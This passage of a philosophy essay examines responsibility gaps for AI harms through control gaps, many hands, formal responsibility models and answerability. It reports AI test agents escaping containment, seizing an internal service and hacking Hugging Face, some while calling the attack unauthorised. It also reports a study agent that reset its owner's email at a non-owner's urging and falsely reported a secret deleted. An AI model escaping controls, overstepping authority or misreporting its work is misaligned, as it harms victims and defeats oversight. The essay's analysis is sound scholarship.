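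The other limit is that the risk someone took may be much smaller than the harm that resulted. Suppose the care home's robots have a 1% chance each year of seriously injuring a resident, and the manager should have bought a model with half that risk. He is at fault for an extra risk of one in 200 a year. If a resident is then disabled for life, that fault seems small compared with the injury. If a gap is defined as a mismatch between the responsibility that seems due and the responsibility people bear, tracing may narrow the gap here without closing it. How much it narrows the gap depends partly on an old dispute about moral luck, over whether a drunk driver who kills someone deserves more blame than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely.

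### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist, so they think this search for enough blame is misguided. They think the real problem is what they call a control gap.

In their later paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define "control gap" using two kinds of control. Causal control is the control an agent actually has over what it does. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An agent has a control gap if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. Since present machines have no moral control, they only need to behave enough as if they did.

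Veluwenkamp and Hindriks judge how much control is enough by looking at risk. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk, but a careful driver dazzled by the sun has no such gap, even if she hits someone. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we may forgive flaws that are part of being human. The people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps. They might do this by giving the machine moral agency, keeping it under meaningful human control, or using safety engineering or social control.

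A control gap can exist long before anyone gets hurt, which makes the idea useful in practice. In the heater case, the gap existed from the first evening the home agent could run the heater without information about whether anyone was in the room. The agent's developer could have found and fixed it without a theory of blame. But the proposal depends on a judgement about which risks are acceptable, and it offers little to someone who is terribly injured by an acceptable one. Whether people can owe that person something without being at fault is a separate dispute.

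Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. If blame is fitting, they reason, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible, so blame cannot be fitting when there is nobody to blame. This is a problem for anyone who says that blame really is fitting in such cases, but less so for the mismatch definition, which requires only that a certain degree of responsibility *seem* fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would answer that the impression is mistaken, but they would have to defend that answer case by case.

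### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it before anyone had explained it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can be present without having this kind of control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects what happens but hardly controls it. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

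The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Judging whether a system tracks the right thing therefore requires asking what it would do if the facts were different. The home agent does not meet the condition. The parent wanted the child to be warm and safe, but the agent would have turned on the heater at bedtime whether or not anyone was in the room.

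The tracing condition requires designers to make sure that people can always trace an outcome to at least one human who helped design or operate the system. That person should properly understand what the system can do. This turns tracing from a way of assigning responsibility after a harm into a requirement that designers have to meet beforehand. Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good, since a weapon could satisfy them while its users pursue an unjust war.

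### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. This incident is a harder case for tracing than the examples philosophers invent. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were involved, and published a much fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Many agents took part, and most of them ran on a research model that the company never meant to release.

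OpenAI gave the agents the task of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It wanted to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some may have had no solution. OpenAI also decided what the agents were permitted to do. It reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that block hacking in its public products. The agents worked in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, although they could install software through an internal service. OpenAI had tested this containment, but the agents got past it by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

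Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and there is no sign that anyone foresaw it. But the company had seen behaviour of a similar kind. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, put together a chronology from OpenAI's disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or decided |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules but did not shut anything down |
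| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert revealed that agents had taken over an internal service as administrators |
| 7 July | After partial repairs, OpenAI resumed the evaluation |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these were not unforeseeable "escapes". Their conclusion is more convincing for July than for May, when OpenAI first set up the tests and had some reason to trust an environment it had checked. By 7 July, agents had already got around the environment's restrictions more than once, so there is a much stronger case for tracing responsibility to the decision to resume than to the original setup.

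Reducing refusals served the purpose of the test, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. Leaving the agents unmonitored did not serve that purpose in the same way, so Porter's question about justification also has a fairly clear answer on this point. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. It later found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

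The agents did not satisfy the tracking condition either. DeBardeleben's view that they were still pursuing OpenAI's objective fits the company's first account, but the August account is more complicated. Many agents already had the answer the test required but carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade it, and some had left their own tasks to help other agents. A few described the attack as unauthorised in their reasoning but continued, while others declined to take part.

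The two companies' statements about responsibility refer to different things. OpenAI first said that its models had driven the incident, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reported that it had called the models "responsible". A critic quoted in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* took such language as blaming the model instead of the company. In August, OpenAI still wrote of actions "that no human directed", but it also said that the incident "should never have occurred" and that its weak response to early warnings had contributed to it.

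Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said OpenAI had got in touch to take responsibility, according to SAN. Yet Estado de Minas' headline on 31 July, *CEO da Hugging Face pede que OpenAI assuma responsabilidade por ciberataque* (2026), reported that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, was still asking it to do so. The two reports are compatible if Wolf meant that OpenAI had admitted responsibility and Delangue wanted more than an admission. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Delangue had asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide computing resources worth $100 million for cyber defence. The details would help OpenAI answer for what happened, and the resources would help repair the harm. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*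 (2026).

In September, an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the incident, claiming that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The claim about knowledge is harder to apply to individuals than to the company. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant the agents' earlier behaviour was, although another team had observed some of it in May. Its account does not identify anyone who both understood those warnings and approved the restart.

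## How responsibility spreads across people and chains of agents

In large organisations, the people who know about a danger are often not the ones who decide what to do about it, as the OpenAI incident showed. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the general difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

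### Many hands

In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that people give up on individual blame too early because they accept excuses they should reject. One such excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an organisation, where one official can easily replace another. But if it excuses the first official, it also excuses every possible replacement, and then no one is responsible.

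Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome without any other sufficient act. Suppose two administrators each tell an AI agent to wipe the same database. Neither instruction was necessary, because the other would have had the same effect. But each would have been necessary without the other, so both administrators caused the loss.

Ignorance is another common excuse. Thompson would still hold an oil executive responsible if she should have known that strong incentives to finish quickly make crews more likely to neglect safety, even without proof that she foresaw what a particular drilling crew would do.

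Even so, Thompson accepts that after an oil spill or a banking crisis, the faults of everyone involved may add up to less blame than the damage seems to call for, which is a responsibility gap on the mismatch definition. He proposes putting specific people in charge of monitoring an organisation's structure and correcting its defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict because people often learn about an organisation's problems from friends who work there. Thompson also admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by involving more people.

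### A decision that nobody supported

A gap can also arise among very few people. *Responsibility Gaps* retells an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a three-member committee of an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund a safety measure. The members have to consider three questions, which Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) sets out: whether the danger is serious enough, whether the measure would be effective enough, and whether employees could bear the loss. Each member favours the pay cut only if her answer to all three is yes. With invented names, the votes might be:

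| Member | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the loss bearable? | Favours the pay cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Olga | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the proposal as a whole, it unanimously rejects the pay cut. But if its rules require a separate vote on each of the three questions, each passes by two to one and the pay cut goes ahead. An employee who feels wronged will have trouble finding anyone to blame, since every member can point out that her own answers implied rejecting the cut.

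Given how the others voted, Ruth, Olga and Lena could each still have stopped the pay cut by changing one of her yes votes to no. But any member who did so would have had to misreport her opinion, and it seems wrong to blame the members for answering honestly. It makes more sense to blame whoever chose the voting procedure, since they could have required a final vote on the whole proposal. Thompson's overseers would have had the job of noticing that nobody required one. A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent by letting it close a customer's account once a majority of three reviewers had approved each item on a checklist.

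### Who could have prevented the harm

Logicians have tried to define responsibility precisely enough to calculate who bears it in such cases. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call an agent "counterfactually responsible" for a harm if the harm happened and the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. They base this on the principle that a person is responsible only if they could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated in 1969 to argue against it.

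In their example, two factories stand beside a river, and 15 kg of pollutant is enough to kill the fish. If factory A dumps 20 kg and factory B dumps 10 kg, only A is counterfactually responsible, because only A could have ensured that the fish lived. If each factory dumps 10 kg, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding back.

The interesting case is the one in which each factory has 20 kg. If they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish live, since the other might dump anyway. So nobody is counterfactually responsible, whichever of them pollutes. Now suppose A decides first and B knows what A has done. This changes some of the results:

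| Who dumps | Both decide at once | A decides first, and B knows A's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | Nobody is responsible | B is responsible |
| Only A | Nobody is responsible | Nobody is responsible for the deaths, but A is responsible for the gap |
| Both | Nobody is responsible | Nobody is responsible for the deaths, but A is responsible for the gap |

If A holds back, B can guarantee that the fish survive, so B is responsible if it then dumps. If A dumps, A can say that B might have killed the fish anyway, and B can say that the fish were already doomed. But A could have guaranteed, by holding back, that someone would be responsible if the fish died. Jiang and Naumov call A's responsibility for this gap second-order responsibility. They compare it to a conference where nobody reviews a paper. The reviewer is responsible if the chair assigned one; otherwise, the chair is responsible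 for the fact that no reviewer is.

A third factory that also has 20 kg and decides last can create a second-order gap, in which nobody is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. The first factory could have prevented that gap too, which makes it third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that if the harm was avoidable and n agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing all earlier choices, then someone is responsible at order n or lower.

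The proof starts with any combination of choices that avoids the harm and works backwards from the last agent. If everyone else has followed the combination, the last agent can complete it and avoid the harm, so it is responsible in the ordinary sense if the harm occurs. The second-to-last agent could therefore have guaranteed, by following its own part, that someone would be responsible for any harm. If it didn't do so and nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense, it is second-order responsible. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent.

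Finding out whether a given arrangement has gaps is harder. Thirty agents who each make one yes-or-no choice can produce more than a billion combinations. Jiang and Naumov show that checking whether responsibility up to order d closes every gap belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution, and that the class gets harder as d rises. For the more general setting in which agents can act many times, as AI agents do, Jiang and Naumov cite a 2024 result by Shi that also guarantees the gaps eventually close, though possibly only at a much higher order.

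Strangely, under the definition, A is not responsible for the fish deaths even when A alone dumps and kills them all, because B might have killed them. This is a weaker version of the excuse that Thompson rejects, since A doesn't have to claim that B *would* have killed the fish. On Thompson's test, A plainly caused the deaths. A does have second-order responsibility, but for the wrong thing. People who fish in the river would blame A for the dead fish, not for failing to ensure that somebody else would be responsible for them.

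No member of Pettit's committee is counterfactually responsible either, since the other two could have outvoted her on every question. Jiang and Naumov report that other researchers therefore use a weaker test for committees, based on whether a member failed to take the most effective action available to prevent the outcome. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved that, even under this test, a committee of this kind can avoid gaps only if one member dictates the decision or different members are responsible for different aspects of the outcome.

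Closing a gap can also leave several people responsible. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call this diffusion and consider it a problem because each person can then blame the others or wait for someone else to act. Suppose two operators can each tell an AI agent to delete a shared database. If one instruction is enough, neither operator can guarantee that the data survive, so there is a gap. Requiring instructions from both closes the gap because either operator can then prevent the deletion. But if the data are deleted, both operators are responsible and each can blame the other.

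A second approval has the opposite effect when it is needed to prevent a harm. In many US states, a prisoner on death row can get clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose both refuse, and the prisoner is executed and later found to be innocent. Neither alone could have guaranteed his survival. Making the board decide first doesn't help, because the governor cannot overrule its refusal and the board can say that the governor might have refused anyway.

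### When the responsible party is a machine

Jiang and Naumov's theorem guarantees that the definition picks out some agent, but that agent could be an AI system. If an AI agent runs factory A, it is the one second-order responsible whenever it dumps. For anyone who thinks AI systems cannot deserve blame, the gap then remains. In a footnote, Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers for now. This is a sensible default, but their definition does not justify it, since the owner makes no choice in the model.

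One could add the owner as a first mover who decides whether to switch the agent on. If the owner leaves it off, B is the only factory that can kill the fish, and B will be responsible if it does. When the agent dumps, the owner is therefore second-order responsible along with the agent. The definition now makes a human responsible, but it doesn't distinguish between an owner who tested the agent for a year and one who never tested it, because it traces the harm to an earlier choice the owner controlled, regardless of whether the owner should have foreseen the harm.

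### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make foresight central. They present a theorem according to which some groups of people and AI agents are impossible to hold fully accountable. In their model, an accountability scheme gives each person or AI agent a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome, and a legitimate scheme has to satisfy four axioms:

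- Attributability: only someone whose action affected the outcome can have a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share can exceed the probability they could have assigned to that type of outcome, given what they knew and did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must be more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem also needs a measure of the AI agents' autonomy. An agent's executive autonomy is the probability that it does something its human supervisor would not approve. Its epistemic autonomy is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Both range from 0 to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply them to get "compound autonomy."

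To find the threshold, draw an arrow from one participant to another whenever the first one's output influences the second. C_min is the smallest closed loop of arrows that includes at least one human and one AI agent, and |C_min| is the number of participants in it. For example, a diagnostic model might inform a treatment model, which advises a physician, who sends updates back to the diagnostic model. That loop has three participants. Let L be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such loops. The theorem says that no scheme can satisfy all four axioms if

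L > 1 − 1/|C_min|

The argument is that some outcomes depend only on what happens inside the loop, so only its participants can have a share of responsibility for them. Each participant's foresight is at most 1 − L, because each has to predict an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden from them. Their shares therefore add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − L), which is less than 100% when L is above the threshold.

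In one of their examples, ten traders and compliance officers work with eight AI trading agents. The smallest loop has three participants, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. At first L is 0.621, and the shares can total up to 3 × 0.379, or about 114%, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If the agents become more autonomous and L rises to 0.700, the maximum falls to 3 × 0.300, or 90%, and the remaining 10% cannot be assigned to anyone.

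The theorem depends on several assumptions about the group. Each AI agent's behaviour must be, or come close to, a weighted mixture of what its human supervisor would want and a policy of its own. The group must contain a feedback loop that includes both humans and machines, and the feedback must settle into a stable pattern. If officials review an AI system's drafts but send nothing back during the same decision, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply. Responsibility must also consist of shares that belong to individuals, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call single-locus accountability. They ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions, but they say this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

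The conflict seems to come mainly from the foreseeability and completeness axioms, which clash even without AI. For example, a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone who is asleep and pulls the trigger. The gun fires and the victim dies. The man acted alone, so completeness gives him 100% of the responsibility. But he could foresee only a one-in-six chance of death, so the foreseeability axiom limits his share to about 17%. The remaining 83% goes to nobody, even though no machine or feedback loop is involved and he is clearly to blame.

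This case is a problem for Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that legitimate schemes always exist when there is no loop or when autonomy is below the threshold. They avoid it in their proof by assuming that the participants' foresight always adds up to at least 100%. The case also suggests that the cap is a mistake. People normally treat foresight as a condition that someone meets or fails to meet, perhaps to some degree. The man with the revolver is fully to blame because he knew he was imposing a serious risk for no good reason.

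The claim that autonomy limits foresight is also doubtful. An agent may form its beliefs without its supervisor's help and still behave predictably. Suppose a trading agent breaks a risk limit in nine sessions out of ten, for reasons its supervisor can't see. The supervisor can predict a breach with 90% confidence before each session, however autonomous the agent is. Tibebu and Shemtaga show at most that the supervisor's information adds little to the prediction, which can still be accurate.

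Adding up the participants' foresight also makes responsibility easier to allocate when more participants are involved, which is the opposite of what Thompson observed. If the smallest loop in the trading example had four participants instead of three, the maximum at the higher level of autonomy would be 4 × 0.300, or 120%, and the deficit would disappear. This happens because the model adds together several people's predictions of the same event as if each person had predicted a different part of it.

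The theorem may also understate the problem for anyone who thinks machines cannot bear responsibility, because it allows shares of responsibility to go to AI agents. If the three participants are one trader and two AI agents, the trader's share at the higher level of autonomy is at most 30%, so at least 70% goes to machines or to nobody. Even at the lower level, where responsibility is fully allocated under the theorem, at least 62% of it goes to the two agents.

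Joint liability avoids the theorem by not dividing responsibility into shares. When three defendants are jointly and severally liable for a loss of $900,000, each owes the full amount, although the victim can collect it only once. Their liabilities add up to 300% of the loss, and none has to match what that defendant could foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga recognise this and cite joint liability as a precedent for the collective schemes they want to develop. They also cite it to support completeness, arguing that the law does not leave part of a loss unallocated. But courts achieve that by making a defendant pay more than the foreseeability axiom would allow, so the example counts against that axiom. Joint liability also settles only who pays, and if one of the three defendants is an AI agent with no money, the other two will bear the whole loss.

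### The agent that reset its owner's email

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents in a setting much less tidy than these models. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, messaging and a lasting memory. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and its own virtual machine, where it could run any command. It could also edit its own instructions, send email and chat with people on Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. The study aimed to find out what could go wrong and does not estimate how often it would.

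In one case, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash gave it a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash revealed that there was a secret, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting messages, but she kept pressing, and it eventually offered to reset its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved this, and approved it again when Ash checked.

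Ash then erased its local email setup and lost access to its mail. Ash's owner had no warning and had to reinstall everything by hand. Shapira and colleagues describe the result as the deletion of the owner's mail server, but the provider's copy of the mailbox survived. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still read the email on the provider's website.

Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for responsibility and do not choose between them. The excuses in this table are ones that each candidate might offer:

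| Candidate | Contribution | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher who made the request | Pressed for the deletion and approved the reset twice | The study had invited her to try to break the agents |
| Ash | Proposed the reset and carried it out | An AI system cannot deserve blame |
| The owner | Did not restrict who could give Ash orders | Knew nothing of the conversation |
| The framework's developers | Made software that let an agent run any command | Did not choose the settings for this agent |
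| The model's provider | Trained a model that gave in to pressure | Did not decide what tools it would have |

The list leaves out the laboratory. Shapira and colleagues blame the framework's developers for the agents' unrestricted access to commands, but they also describe that access as one of their own choices for the project. In a company, the deployer would make this choice. The deployer is a stronger candidate for responsibility than the developers, because it knew which agents had this access and who could talk to them.

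The reset is not a very good example of Shapira and colleagues' claim that agents can cause outcomes for which no single person can reasonably claim responsibility. Leaving aside that it was an experiment, the person who made the request had control, and Ash had warned her that the step was drastic. The owner could also have made the reset impossible by withholding access to commands. Several people could therefore have prevented it, which is closer to diffusion of responsibility than to a gap. If the request had come from an anonymous stranger, it would be harder to hold anyone to account, because the person most to blame would be out of reach and the victim would have to turn to people who were less at fault.

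In another case in the study, someone who was not an owner got an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a document of rules that outsiders could edit. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had done damage because of those rules, its owner might never have heard of the person who wrote them or known that the two agents had been in contact.

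### Liability firebreaks

Chains of agents can also form on purpose, when one agent hands part of its task to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for such chains. Suppose an accountant asks her AI assistant to move her clients' files to a cheaper storage service. The assistant delegates the move to a migration agent, which delegates the removal of duplicates to a third agent, and the third agent deletes some of the originals too.

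Under Tomašev and colleagues' basic rule, nobody can escape accountability by blaming a subcontractor. The assistant answers to the accountant for the whole task, the migration agent answers to the assistant, and the agent that removed the files answers to the migration agent. Each one has to check the next one's work and pass back a signed record of the check. Claims for compensation follow the same contracts. However, they doubt this is enough in a long chain, because the person at the start cannot reasonably inspect agents several steps away. Each agent may also pass on any instruction that does not obviously break a rule, without considering whether it still serves the original purpose.

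They therefore suggest liability firebreaks, which are points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against the agents it hires. In the example, the migration agent would have to do one or the other before it let another agent delete anything. The system would also keep a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

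Like factory A when it dumps first, an agent that passes the task on without doing either could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for any loss, but did not. A firebreak prevents this by making the agent choose one of the two options before the work continues. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the idea, and both options have practical difficulties.

An AI agent has no money of its own, so a company or person has to be able to pay for any liability it accepts. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents post a financial stake before starting work and that insurers cover other losses. If the migration agent's stake is $1,000 and replacing the files costs $40,000, the other $39,000 has to come from its operator or an insurer. The insurer needs a reasonable estimate of how often such losses happen and how large they are, which is easier to make for an agent that moves files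 than for a general-purpose agent whose tasks change every day.

Stopping to ask the principal keeps a human in control, but it can slow the work down, and people who get too many requests start to approve them without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore let routine steps go ahead and save interruptions for uncertain or important ones, with stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions such as deleting a database. They also warn against adding people to a chain merely to absorb liability. To avoid that here, the request to the accountant would have to list the files the third agent could delete and state whether she had a backup. If she were only asked to let the migration continue, she would be approving a deletion she knew nothing about.

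## Whether people remain responsible without fault

An AI system may hurt someone even when everyone around it has done their job properly, as the care-home robot hurt Tom. Some philosophers argue that people can be responsible for such harm without being at fault. Others think that such cases leave no responsibility gap, or even that the absence of responsibility can be good.

### The lorry driver

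A lorry driver who is sober, alert and well trained runs over a child who dashes into the road. The philosopher Bernard Williams used this case to describe agent-regret, the particular sorrow of someone who wishes that their own action had not led to such an outcome. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that the driver is also responsible for the death, in the sense that he owes the child's parents an answer. He calls this strict moral answerability, where "strict" means that it does not depend on fault. A person has it if two conditions hold:

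- Causation: the person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- Obligation: the person already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

The driver meets both conditions, since he hit the child and all drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people. The parents may therefore ask him what happened and what precautions he took, and he has to reply. He can answer simply that he did his best and it wasn't enough. Kiener thinks he owes them this answer even if they already know he drove carefully, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

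To support this, Kiener borrows a principle from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When someone fails to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise, even if he was justified in staying at home. The driver can no longer keep the child safe, but he can show the parents respect by answering to them. If he told them that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them further.

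The father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver did everything his duty required. Kiener recognises this difference but says that the driver fell short in another sense, because his precautions did not secure the outcome they were meant to. A critic could answer that the duty was only to take care, so the driver has nothing left to make good. Kiener offers his view as the best explanation of why it would be wrong for the driver to shrug off the death, not as a proof. A rival explanation is that anyone caught up in a death should be kind to the family. But that would apply equally to a passenger in the lorry, and the parents could hardly claim that the passenger owed them an account. Kiener's view better explains this difference between the driver and the passenger.

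The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. He thinks people are answerable for what reflects their judgement, and the driver neither saw any reason to hit a pedestrian nor has grounds to drive differently in future. The disagreement is partly about the word "answerable", since Shoemaker is asking what the accident reveals about the driver, while Kiener is asking what the driver owes the parents.

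### The autonomous lorry

If software drives the lorry, no single person is in the driver's position. Engineers wrote the control software, testers tried it in unusual conditions, compliance officers checked it against safety standards, and a user set off in the lorry. Kiener argues that all of them can meet his two conditions.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a vehicle up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the software speeds the vehicle up, the tyres slip and the vehicle crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because answerability is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. The size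 of a person's contribution may affect how strong their obligation to answer is, but not whether they have one. His account therefore avoids the difficulty in Tibebu and Shemtaga's model, in which shares of responsibility must add up to 100%.

For the second condition, Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a duty to guard against the risks normally associated with it. This assumption is reasonable when a lorry hits a pedestrian, but less clearly so when nobody associates the harm with the system, as when a lifting robot learns to lock residents in their rooms. If nobody had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, Kiener's conditions do not make anyone answerable for it.

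Where the conditions do hold, the result is what Kiener calls responsibility abundance, which creates a dilemma. If 300 people contributed to the lorry, the child's parents cannot question them all, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust, since the others are answerable too.

How unjust this is depends on what happens to the people singled out. Sending one of the 300 to prison would be very unfair. Asking one of them to meet the parents and explain the failure is a much smaller burden, and choosing the person who understands it best is not arbitrary. There may also be few candidates. In the heater case, the neighbour could probably question the parent, the maker and the agent's developer in an afternoon.

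### Whether an answer is enough

The neighbour might listen to all three and still want someone to blame. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap requires a need for responsibility as well as its absence. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but this is not a gap because nobody needs to be. He argues that once people have a fair and workable practice of answering to one another, it is unclear what further need blame would meet. Blame is still appropriate if the answers reveal a fault, but people should not assume in advance that they need to find one.

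Explanations do not meet the need for compensation. The neighbour's flat will still be burnt, and Kiener keeps the duty to answer separate from any duty to pay. Answerability may also do little to prevent further harm. Kiener says that it encourages care, which is plausible when the person who has to answer could also make the system safer. A driver who has killed a child will dread meeting the parents, and so would most people who imagine themselves in his place. But the claim is much less plausible for a company whose vehicles kill forty people a year, because it can leave the answering to a press office that sends standard letters.

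### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that developers owe more than an explanation. In one example, a young child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. People would expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand something about being parents. Goetze calls the parents' responsibility vicarious. Other examples include the owner of a dog that bites a passer-by and an employee who apologises for damage her company did to the environment.

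Goetze explains these cases by moral entanglement, which exists when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. The parents have shaped how the child behaves, although the child acts independently. An entangled person has reason to take on some of the duties a guilty person would have, such as apologising and helping the victim. This reason is stronger when the connection is more important to the person's identity, and in the strongest cases it is an obligation. Parents usually have to apologise for their children, whereas a citizen may only have some reason to apologise for a war crime her country committed.

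Developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, decide what to reward and judge when training is complete. In one of Goetze's examples, an armed drone mistakes a girl talking on a walkie-talkie for a fighter and kills her. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but the developers, the military personnel who used the drone and the politicians who authorised it should still apologise, explain what happened and offer compensation if they can. The developers should also try to prevent it from happening again, or perhaps give up military work. Goetze does not think strict legal liability is a substitute for these moral obligations, because it can make someone pay without settling what that person morally owes.

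This covers more people than Kiener's account, since the employee who apologises for her company need not have contributed to the damage. But suppose two engineers wrote equal parts of the drone's targeting software. One has devoted her life to the work, and the other is a contractor who thinks of himself as a musician. The appeal to identity would seem to make her obligation to the girl's family stronger than his, which is odd because they did the same thing.

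Goetze could reply that the professional role matters however the engineers feel about it, because professionals are best placed to anticipate and correct harm. But Goetze criticises professional codes of conduct for relying on this point, since being well placed to act does not show that someone is responsible. It would be simpler to say that both engineers meet Kiener's two conditions, which don't depend on anyone's identity. Both helped to cause the death, and both had a duty to guard against it.

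### Accepting responsibility in advance

In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a sufficiently senior person should volunteer beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, including blame and punishment for its crimes. They would make this a condition of holding command. They compare it to a patient accepting the risks of surgery by consenting to it, and to a new employee taking on the duties of a job.

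Kiener has also defended the idea that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, but in 2022 he rejected this version. Suppose the weapon kills surrendering soldiers. If the commander was careless, she deserves blame anyway, and her earlier promise adds nothing. If she did everything right, she is not at fault, and no promise can change that. Punishing her would then be unfair, because she could not foresee what the weapon would do. Letting her decide case by case whether to accept responsibility would be fairer, but then nobody could rely on her to accept it.

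He seems right that agreeing to accept blame does not make a person deserve it. But accepting a post can change what someone ought to do. A commander who has agreed to answer for a weapon has a duty to find out how its makers tested it and when it fails. If she doesn't, she is at fault where an officer without that duty would not be. Because she accepted the post, she can later deserve blame, but only for what she herself neglects. The comparison with a new job supports this conclusion better than it supports blaming her for everything the weapon does.

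Kiener proposed in 2022 that people can take on answerability, before or after the harm. He drew on the philosopher David Owens, who explains promises by people's interest in having some control over what others are obliged to do. Someone whose friend has promised to help her move house can insist on it or let him off. Similarly, a victim has an interest in being owed an explanation, rather than getting one as a favour. Only people involved in developing or using the system can take on answerability for it, since a stranger who claimed responsibility would do little for the victim and might distract attention from those who should come forward. Taking on answerability is usually voluntary, but it may be obligatory if the harm is severe and nobody else could do it meaningfully. An employer could also make it a condition of certain jobs, which would be less harsh than requiring someone to accept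 punishment.

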